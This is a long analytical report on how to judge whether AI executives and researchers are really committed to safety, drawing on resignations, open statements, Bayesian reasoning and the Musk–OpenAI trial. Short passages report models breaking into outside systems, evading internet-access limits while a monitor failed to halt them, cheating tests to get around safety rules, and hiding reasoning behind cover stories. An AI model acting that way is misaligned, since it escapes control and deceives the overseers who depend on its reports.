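Luis's question assumes that people who really fear AI would act on the fear. Some do and many don't, and some people leave AI companies for reasons that have little to do with extinction. To sort these cases out, it helps to separate four grades of concern. (They are this report's own scheme, not a standard one.)

1. Awareness: the person can state the argument that AI might cause a catastrophe.
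2. Belief: the person gives that risk serious weight.
3. Priority: the person would give up speed, profit or power to reduce it.
4. Conduct: the person has done so.

A committed safetyist believes that the risk from AI is serious, ranks reducing it above competing aims, and has given something up to act on that ranking.

People can stop at any grade. The technology journalist Carl Franzen stops at awareness. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he describes the fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity on purpose or by accident, but rejects it because he thinks an AI that powerful would also be intelligent enough to value human beings. An engineer might go one step further and believe there is a 10% chance of disaster, yet still want her company to move as fast as it can because she finds the work fascinating and the likely outcome wonderful.

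Someone can also prioritize safety without acting on it. A new employee might be willing to give up all her shares for safety but not own any yet. Or she might own them, sincerely expect to give them up, and find when the time comes that she would rather keep them. Other people mostly have to infer her priorities from her actions, which can mislead them, since someone who quits to reduce the risk looks much like someone who quits after a quarrel over pay.

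Group membership doesn't prove any of the four. Matthew Barnett calls himself an effective altruist and opposes slowing AI down. A student can join a campus AI safety club because her friends are in it. Members have probably heard the arguments, but hearing them doesn't make someone committed. Plenty of people who are worried about AI don't belong to any group.

### Why a public warning is weak evidence

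An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone is clearly aware of the argument. It's harder to conclude anything more, because there are several possible reasons to give such a warning:

- Sincerity: the executive believes it and wants people to act.
- Publicity: a product that could end the world sounds impressive. As Alexander puts the cynics' case, an AI smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough for "your business workflow".
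- Distraction: newspapers that are writing about extinction have less space for present harms, such as plagiarism and water use.
- Regulatory capture: the company wants regulation to serve its own interests, for example through rules that only a few large companies can meet.

An executive could also believe every word and notice that the warnings are good for business.

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

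According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei also rejected the charge. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check its motives directly, but we would expect a company seeking regulatory capture to support rules that burden small rivals more than itself. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, burdens Anthropic but not most startups, because it covers only the most advanced models. Sacks could reply that the law would also burden any startup that tried to catch up.

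### Alexander's reply and Karpf's

In October 2026 Alexander called the publicity, distraction and capture stories "clearly false", and gave three arguments.

Alexander argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites the 2024 survey of AI researchers and Geoffrey Hinton, who quit Google in 2023 to warn people. Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year Hinton quit. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton was until he left Google.

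This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, but an executive can still exploit it for commercial reasons, even if the danger is real.

Alexander's next argument deals with this better. He says company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and in some cases before they worked in the industry. Amodei, for example, took part in a long written debate with Yudkowsky and others about superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. He had no product to sell then, so he probably didn't make up the worry to sell one. This is good evidence of belief but weaker evidence of priority, because a person can keep the same belief for 13 years while the price of acting on it rises from nothing to billions of dollars.

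Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Companies sometimes try dumb things, so that doesn't rule them out. But the backlash of September 2026 gives his argument some support, because if Anthropic wanted friendly federal regulation, it got hostility from the White House instead.

David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, is much less sympathetic to the AI safety movement, but he also thinks the insiders are sincere. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Karpf (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the warnings weren't just marketing, but he didn't think this was a reason to believe them. By his account, almost everyone in AI safety also belongs to the rationalist community, whose members have talked themselves into the same extreme conclusions. He added that dire warnings feed the hype whatever the speaker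 intends.

The claim about "practically the entire" community fits badly with the 2024 survey, which found the same fear among many academics. But Karpf is right to distinguish what people believe from what is true. Commitment depends only on the belief. A person can give up everything for a mistaken belief, so we can learn a lot about someone from a resignation that required sacrifice, but much less about AI.

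Karpf has a lower opinion of the people in charge, and expects Altman, Musk and even Amodei to say whatever suits their immediate interests and abandon promises that become inconvenient. He therefore doubts that the industry's leaders have the priority, though he grants that people in the industry have the belief.

### How much different kinds of evidence are worth

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, lets us compare a warning with a sacrifice as evidence of commitment. All the numbers here are invented.

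Suppose that 300 of 1,000 AI executives are committed. Suppose also that 90% of the committed executives give public warnings, and so do 60% of the others, for publicity or some other reason. Then 690 executives give warnings, of whom 270 are committed and 420 are not. Hearing an executive give a warning therefore raises the chance that she is committed from 30% to about 39%.

Giving up a fortune is much rarer. Suppose 20% of the committed executives do it and only 1% of the others. That is 60 people in the first group and seven in the second, so an executive who gives up a fortune has a 60 in 67 chance, or about 90%, of being committed.

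| What we learn about the executive | Committed | Uncommitted | Chance she is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| She gave a public warning | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| She gave up a fortune | 60 | 7 | 90% |
| She did not give up a fortune | 240 | 693 | 26% |

In general, if *p* is the starting probability, *a* is the share of committed people who do something and *b* is the share of uncommitted people who do it, the new probability is

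*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 1.5 for the warning and 20 for the fortune. Giving up money, power or standing is good evidence only because people without the belief seldom do it. If both groups were equally likely to do it, it would not be evidence of commitment, however much they gave up.

In the last row of the table, learning that an executive has kept his fortune lowers the probability that he is committed only from 30% to about 26%, because 80% of the committed executives in this example keep theirs too. Keeping the money is therefore weak evidence for the argument, often made by critics, that an executive can't really believe in the danger or he would have walked away from the money.

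Refusing to make a sacrifice for safety is stronger evidence that someone isn't committed when the sacrifice is small and the situation clearly calls for it. Suppose an executive's safety team asks for a two-week delay, and 80% of committed executives would agree to it, compared with 30% of the others. If there was a 30% chance that she was committed before she was asked, a refusal lowers it to about 11%.

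Ten warnings are not much stronger evidence of commitment than one, because someone who warns for publicity will happily do it again. A second warning would raise the 39% to 49% if it were independent of the first, but it isn't, so the actual increase is smaller.

The 90% also depends heavily on the guess that only 1% of uncommitted executives would give up a fortune. If 5% would, perhaps because they expect to make another elsewhere, the figure drops to 63%. To judge a real departure, we need to know what the person gave up and how likely someone without the belief would have been to leave.

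### Jan Leike

Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI far more capable than people. Both left in May 2024. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time", according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). He accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products".

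OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research. Less than 10 days later, it announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to evaluate and develop the company's safeguards. Altman was a member, so he would help oversee his own decisions. In the same blog post, OpenAI said it was training its next frontier model.

Leike gave up his position at OpenAI, then the best-known AI company, but he soon took a similar job at Anthropic, and there is no public figure for any money he lost. His departure is good evidence that he disagreed with OpenAI about safety and was willing to embarrass it in public, but weaker evidence that he would give up a career in AI, because he didn't have to.

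Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI the same year is a clearer case of financial sacrifice. By Alexander's account, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity (shares an employee has already earned). Kokotajlo may not have lost the money in the end, but his willingness to lose it is what matters for judging his commitment.

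### Jacob Coxon

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of its general abilities from huge amounts of data, and was not on a safety team. When he resigned in September 2026, he said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, his employers over the previous three years, was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he wrote that the companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

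Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest, according to his interview with Axios, which Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

He still owns shares in OpenAI, though, so he could gain from hype about AI in general. But accusing OpenAI of recklessness probably wouldn't raise its share price.

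Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. Because he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, his resignation is weaker evidence of wrongdoing there, but it is probably stronger evidence of his own commitment, since he was not leaving to escape a scandal.

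Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment, but people at Anthropic soon agreed with much of what Coxon said. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026), who complained that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

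Karpf, a skeptic, granted that Coxon had quit a very well-paid job, but predicted that he would have another one in AI safety within a week. If that was likely, Coxon risked less than it seems, though a new salary wouldn't necessarily replace the shares. Other skeptics attacked former employees personally. Johnston describes long threads "exposing" people who had warned about AI, along with newspaper pieces that looked planted to him.

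### David Robinson

Robinson left OpenAI less than a month after Coxon left Anthropic. In three and a half years at the company, he had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without the care he thought it needed (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

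He mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

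凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, gives more of Robinson's reasoning. OpenAI tightened its security after the break-in, but another model in training then got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, as it was designed to do. Robinson also quoted Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, and his warning about an irreversible loss of control. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, trial and error has to end, because nobody may get a second try.

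David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. A week later he told NPR that the company's "culture is broken", as Simon (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

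OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. That last statement comes close to denying Robinson's argument, since he thought OpenAI had already failed to keep its models under control.

Many online commenters, some of whose reactions 凤凰网 collected, were more interested in Robinson's money. One proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Another summed up Robinson's message as "I've made enough money in AI, and now I can speak freely". Some suspected guerrilla marketing for OpenAI's stock market listing. A defender replied that people without money can't afford to speak out, and that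 having money doesn't make a person's claims false.

The proposal for disclosure is good, even if the people making it were mostly being rude. None of the reports on Robinson's departure gives a figure for what he gave up. After three and a half years he had probably earned a large part of his shares already, so leaving may have cost him proportionally much less than it cost Coxon. But if he still owns those shares, a damaging essay about OpenAI was against his financial interests. His resignation shows belief, but how far it shows priority depends on facts about his finances that he hasn't made public.

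### Other reasons to leave, and a reason to stay

Resigning from an AI company doesn't always show a commitment to safety. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. The same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and the danger that ChatGPT would manipulate its users. She may also have made a sacrifice in protest, but her protest wasn't about extinction.

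Some people who leave are fired. Shortly before Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders don't know what the information was, so they can't tell whether the three were careless or trying to warn somebody. Even a resignation can have several causes at once, such as exhaustion, a better offer, or a dislike of one's boss that makes the company's safety failures easier to notice.

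Staying is just as hard to interpret. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and kept his job. If the most worried people all quit, the remaining staff will be less worried on average and may be too relaxed when they discuss whether a model is safe. A committed person might stay to prevent that, but someone who stays for the salary would probably give the same explanation.

People who take the risk seriously disagree about whether it is better to quit and raise the alarm. Alexander has argued against that strategy. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that people need "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that quitting loudly works. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) is also uncomfortable with the idea that the "good guys" should build dangerous AI first.

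## Whether a builder of advanced AI can be a safetyist

Before the resignations of 2026, people who worry about AI were already divided over whether the "good guys" should build dangerous AI first. In October 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, sorted the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). He describes Camp A as people who would "race to superintelligence safely". They think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country had better build it first. People in Camp B oppose any race because they expect it to lead to uncontrollable AI, tyranny or extinction.

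Tegmark also thinks Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. Under such standards, companies could still build powerful tools for science or medicine but couldn't build superintelligence until it met the standards. He notes that people disagree about whether it ever could.

Few people in Camp A would describe themselves as racing, and some readers disliked being asked to sort people into camps at all. A reply called *Plan 1 and Plan 2* says the framing is counterproductive. Another reader complained that the title encouraged people to think about sides instead of particular beliefs. Someone who sided with Tegmark dismissed talk of nuanced views, comparing it to saying that statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer had a nuanced view.

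### Two statements as a test

Tegmark cites two public statements as evidence for the split. One, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence calling for a global priority on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Sutskever all signed it. It doesn't specify who should reduce the risk or what anyone should give up to do so, and people from both camps could agree with it.

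The second statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, demands much more. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute launched it on October 22, 2025, with signers as different as Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures.

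Tegmark says he personally offered the CEOs of all the American frontier companies the 2025 statement, which would have limited their work, and none of them signed it. Several had earlier signed the statement about the danger.

Tegmark warns against concluding that everyone paid by a frontier company belongs to Camp A. An employee of one leading company told him they would have signed but feared for their career. He offered to hold such signatures back until five or ten colleagues had agreed to sign. An OpenAI employee replied under the post that nobody there would suffer for signing, and that they knew of no one who had felt pushback for supporting SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety.

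This employee still wouldn't sign. They thought the statement was too vague, since people don't agree on what superintelligence is, and they expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy. Another commenter, who had signed in 2023, liked the first condition but not the second, because they had lost faith in direct democracy after decades of living in California. Tegmark responds to the vagueness objection by saying that legislators can settle the definitions once there is enough political will for a ban.

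*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that the proposal only required adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". His description is generous, since the text uses the word "prohibition", but he is right that the prohibition could end.

The test works best on people who would have to give something up. Prince Harry doesn't have an AI company that the statement would restrict, so he gave up very little by signing. An AI company's CEO would have given up something significant, so refusing to sign counts somewhat against the CEO's commitment. It counts less if the CEO has a good objection to the wording, as the OpenAI employee arguably did.

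### The builder's argument

A person in Camp A doesn't have to be greedy or careless. Shaya Zarkesh, an early employee of Anthropic who resigned in the late summer of 2026, still thinks the company began with a sincere belief. As Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes it, the world would be better off if the people developing AGI understood its risks and would accept real costs to avoid them. The full argument has four premises:

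1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever careful people do.
2. Careful builders at the front of the field gain influence over how it goes.
3. They will use that influence even when it costs them.
4. Their entry doesn't speed up the race by more than their influence helps.

A person who puts preventing a catastrophe first has a good reason to build AI if all four claims are true, but she needs a different reason if any of them is false.

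### Whether someone will build it anyway

Shortly before Jacob Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organization that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says many safety researchers feel trapped because they think that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He objects that people are choosing to build this technology and could choose otherwise. When every company keeps going because it expects the others to, the expectation is partly self-fulfilling.

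The builder can reply that one company can't end the race by leaving it. Benton partly agrees. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that companies might violate current antitrust law if they agreed to hold back together. One of Tegmark's readers mentioned the 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA research (joining genetic material from different organisms), which biologists observed without any law requiring it, though much less money depended on that research than on AI.

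The first premise is therefore plausible for a company acting alone, but much less so for all the companies and their governments acting together. A builder who relies on this premise should welcome an enforceable rule that binds everybody, because it would remove her reason to build. The 2025 statement called for such a rule. She could still reject it as unenforceable, but her rivals' unwillingness to stop on their own is a poor reason to oppose a rule that would make them stop.

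Protesters outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 asked for even less. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, one of their demands was that CEOs promise to pause if everyone else does too. A builder who made this promise would not have to give up anything until her rivals agreed to pause.

### What a place at the front is worth

Yoshua Bengio says many leaders of AI companies share his concerns. But he told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI.

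There is some evidence for this belief. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing". The *Pacing the Frontier* petition, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, popularized it, and in September Altman, Amodei and Musk endorsed the idea. An outsider's phrase probably would not have reached all three so quickly.

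But an employee has influence only as long as her employer allows it, and Wang was one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed shortly before David Robinson resigned. She, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni wrote to the company's safety committees that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They added that if conduct considered normal a month earlier could now get someone fired, everyone had to guess what was allowed.

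Zarkesh objects that Anthropic's good example will do little to change companies that don't trust it, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, a Chinese summary of the letter, gives an example of the mistrust. When OpenAI voluntarily published data on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model is learning, people at Anthropic were inclined to see a competitive tactic rather than a sincere attempt to cooperate. Zarkesh suspects they favored this interpretation because, if OpenAI was serious about safety, Anthropic would have to reconsider whether its own racing helped the world.

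Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with doing important alignment research, bringing in outside evaluators, and advancing the debate on regulation. Rivals can use published research without trusting the people who did it. So this part of the second premise holds up fairly well, although it is a better argument for doing the research than for being first.

### Whether careful builders will accept the cost

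The third premise troubles Zarkesh most. If you think your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that by September 2026 Anthropic had also dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks.

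A company that considers its own lead a safety measure can describe almost any compromise as good for safety, and its employees may believe it, whereas a company that only wants money at least knows when it is trading safety for profit. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two companies apart. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, said it is hard to trust people's stated motives when they "lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking".

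The best reply is that companies sometimes hold back. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In September 2026, after OpenAI scrapped its Astra 6.1 model, Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that this looked like a good decision but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it. Such decisions are encouraging, but nobody outside can tell how much the companies gave up or whether they would do the same if a rival were close behind. A promise to stop at a stated danger level, with outsiders checking, would be much more convincing.

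### How much one more company speeds the race

Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, illustrated the fourth premise by saying that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's work at the frontier has sped up the whole race. According to 杨, the letter argues that competition from Anthropic may have pushed OpenAI and Google to focus more on AI that improves itself. It may also have helped Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on another's answers).

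A simple model shows what the fourth premise requires. Let *c* be the risk of catastrophe if a careless company builds superintelligence first, *s* the risk if the careful company does, and *f* the chance that the careful company gets there first. Suppose its entry also hurries everyone, which leaves less time for safety work and adds *h* to the risk, whoever wins. Entering the race then reduces the overall risk only if

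*f*(*c* − *s*) > *h*.

To take invented numbers, suppose the risk is 30% with a careless winner and 20% with a careful one, and the careful company has a one-in-three chance of winning. Its entry is worth about 3.3 percentage points of risk. If the lost time adds two points, the company was right to enter, but if it adds five, the company made things worse. (The model leaves out influence on rivals, which would help the builder's case.)

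Builders can reply that one more company hardly changes the speed of a race that already has so many, so *h* is small. But a crowded race also makes *f* small. With ten equally strong companies, the careful one has a one-in-ten chance of winning, and its entry is worth only one point. It can improve its chances by racing harder, but that also raises *h*.

The argument also holds only if *s* is lower than *c*. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, it may not matter much who builds it. One of Tegmark's readers used to think "let's build it before someone evil", but gave that up after realizing how hard alignment is. People who work at a company are badly placed to estimate the difference between *s* and *c*, because they are judging how much better they are than their competitors.

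### The quarrel in late 2026

On October 8, 2026, Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. He grants that there are "real reasons" to stay, above all access to information and resources the public doesn't have. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

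Bengio rejects both common forms of the first premise: that China must not reach self-improving AI before the United States, and that each American company must beat the rest because only it would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. He quotes Altman's words to the UN Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us", and says the CEOs don't act as if they believe it.

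He also writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, that is safetyism in the 2018 sense, but he probably doesn't mean it that way, since he is building AI himself. His nonprofit, LawZero, aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He tells readers that LawZero lacks time "and people like you", so the letter is partly a recruitment appeal. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but many of the people he wants to persuade would be leaving one attempt to build safe AI for another.

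In November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

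The sources described two technical problems. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on the tests, which can include getting around safety rules. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehavior, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story".

Some employees thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

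Anthropic's second point matters to the builder's argument because a company that keeps a dangerous model to itself gives up sales but can still use the model to develop the next one faster. Withholding a release may therefore do little to slow the race. Axios's sources were anonymous, and it didn't say what share of employees they spoke for, so we can't conclude from its report that most staff want to stop.

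Tegmark's two camps were also becoming harder to tell apart. By Bengio's account, Altman and Amodei gave speeches at the Security Council "very similar" to his own, and Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Camp A was supposed to prefer voluntary commitments, but both men were now asking for something closer to Camp B's policies while their companies kept training models.

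### Who counts as a safetyist

On a strict definition, a safetyist won't help build more capable frontier AI until somebody knows how to control it, so no builder qualifies, whatever their reasons. Ingrid, the invented researcher who studies deceptive models, might not qualify either if she works at a frontier company. A user in the forum thread *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* defended a strict standard, saying people are right to distrust anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone but doesn't conclude "shut it down". Another replied that there are many positions between banning new data centers and cheering the companies on.

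The strict definition is easy to apply, because anyone can find out whether a person runs an AI company. But whether building AI makes a catastrophe more likely is a factual question, and a definition can't settle it. If the four premises were true, refusing to build would make a catastrophe more likely, yet a person would have to refuse in order to count as a safetyist.

If safetyism is defined by motive, a safetyist is someone who does whatever she believes will best prevent a catastrophe, so some builders may qualify. But a builder who only wants money can recite the same four premises as a sincere one. To count as committed, a builder would also have to reach the last of the four grades of concern by giving something up.

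The most useful sign of a builder's sincerity is her willingness to stop, because if she would keep building after the premises no longer held, she has some other reason for building. A sincere builder should be able to say what evidence would change her mind about each premise, and she should support enforceable limits that bind her own company as well as its rivals.

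## Two disputed cases: Elon Musk and Sam Altman

Musk and Altman both used a version of the builder's argument when they co-founded OpenAI in 2015. They thought someone would build very powerful AI, and they didn't want it to be Google. Each has since accused the other of caring more about control or money than about safety, and they did so under oath in the spring of 2026. The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced weeks of testimony, so outsiders know more about these two men than about most executives.

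### Musk's early warnings

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He thought AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that some regulatory oversight might be wise. Three months later he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. Alexander's point that AI leaders gave these warnings before they had companies to promote fits Musk fairly well. He had invested in DeepMind, but he didn't run an AI company.

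At the trial Musk said OpenAI grew out of a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page, to whom he no longer speaks. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he had asked Page in a private conversation what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans.

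An email from the time is better evidence. In April 2016 Musk wrote to Sam Teller, an aide, that the wise course was to approach AI with caution and make sure its power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He added, "That is why we created OpenAI." The email reads a little like a draft for the press, so we shouldn't put too much weight on the fact that it was private. But it shows he knew the argument and connected it to his work on OpenAI.

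Musk also gave OpenAI roughly $38 million, far less than the $1 billion he had pledged, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The donation was less than 1% of his fortune, and a billionaire who merely found AI interesting, or wanted to spite Google, might have given as much.

### Who would control OpenAI

By 2017 the founders had realized they needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk wanted to be its CEO and hold a majority stake. Altman testified that Musk promised to keep control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract that said so. When the other founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman called this moment "hair-raising".

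Musk could defend his demand on safety grounds. If superintelligence will give enormous power to whoever controls it, and you trust yourself more than anyone else, you should want to control it. But someone who simply likes power would want the same thing. Musk's terms help distinguish between the two explanations. If he wanted control only to get OpenAI safely through its early years, he could have put an end date in writing. Leaving AGI to his children is also hard to reconcile with an email saying that no one person should control AI.

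Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Early that year, Greg Brockman, another founder, had written to him that OpenAI should put more effort into safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". So the founders were still discussing extinction among themselves while they argued over shares and job titles.

Musk told the jury that people who want to profit from AI must not control it, or it could end up "killing us all", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He later acknowledged that his AI company, xAI, is for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, didn't dispute that AI is dangerous, but suggested that Musk became more concerned about safety whenever somebody else was in charge.

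The court did not decide which man was right about the other. On Musk's third day of testimony, the judge cut off his talk of extinction as outside the scope of the case, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

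### From the pause letter to xAI

In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause. He had registered xAI as a company earlier that month, and he launched it publicly in July.

Critics often call this hypocrisy. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) reports Musk's explanation that AGI seemed to be coming anyway, so he could be "a spectator or a participant", and a spectator can't do much to influence the outcome. He also didn't want one company to dominate AI. These are almost exactly the first two premises of the builder's argument, and nobody had paused when he said this.

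The timing does make his signature nearly worthless as evidence of commitment, though. A six-month halt would have cost OpenAI its lead. It would have cost xAI nothing, because xAI had no model close to GPT-4, and the halt would have given it time to catch up. A person with no fear of AI at all would have had a good business reason to sign. (He may well have signed out of fear anyway.)

Musk also had an unusual theory of how to make AI safe. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", and that such an AI would want to keep humanity around because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. This is a weak guarantee, because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as scientists sometimes harm the mice they study.

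### What Musk means by safety

By 2024 Musk was also using "safety" in a second sense. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes him as leading an effort to "rebrand" AI safety as the removal of guardrails that keep AI from saying racist or otherwise offensive things. Musk said that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth is politically incorrect.

Part of this bears on catastrophe. A model trained to say things it represents as false might become more willing to deceive its developers about other matters, and researchers who fear AI takeover worry a great deal about deception. But most guardrails don't require lying. A chatbot that declines to write an antisemitic joke hasn't said anything false, so removing that guardrail doesn't make anyone safer from a rogue AI.

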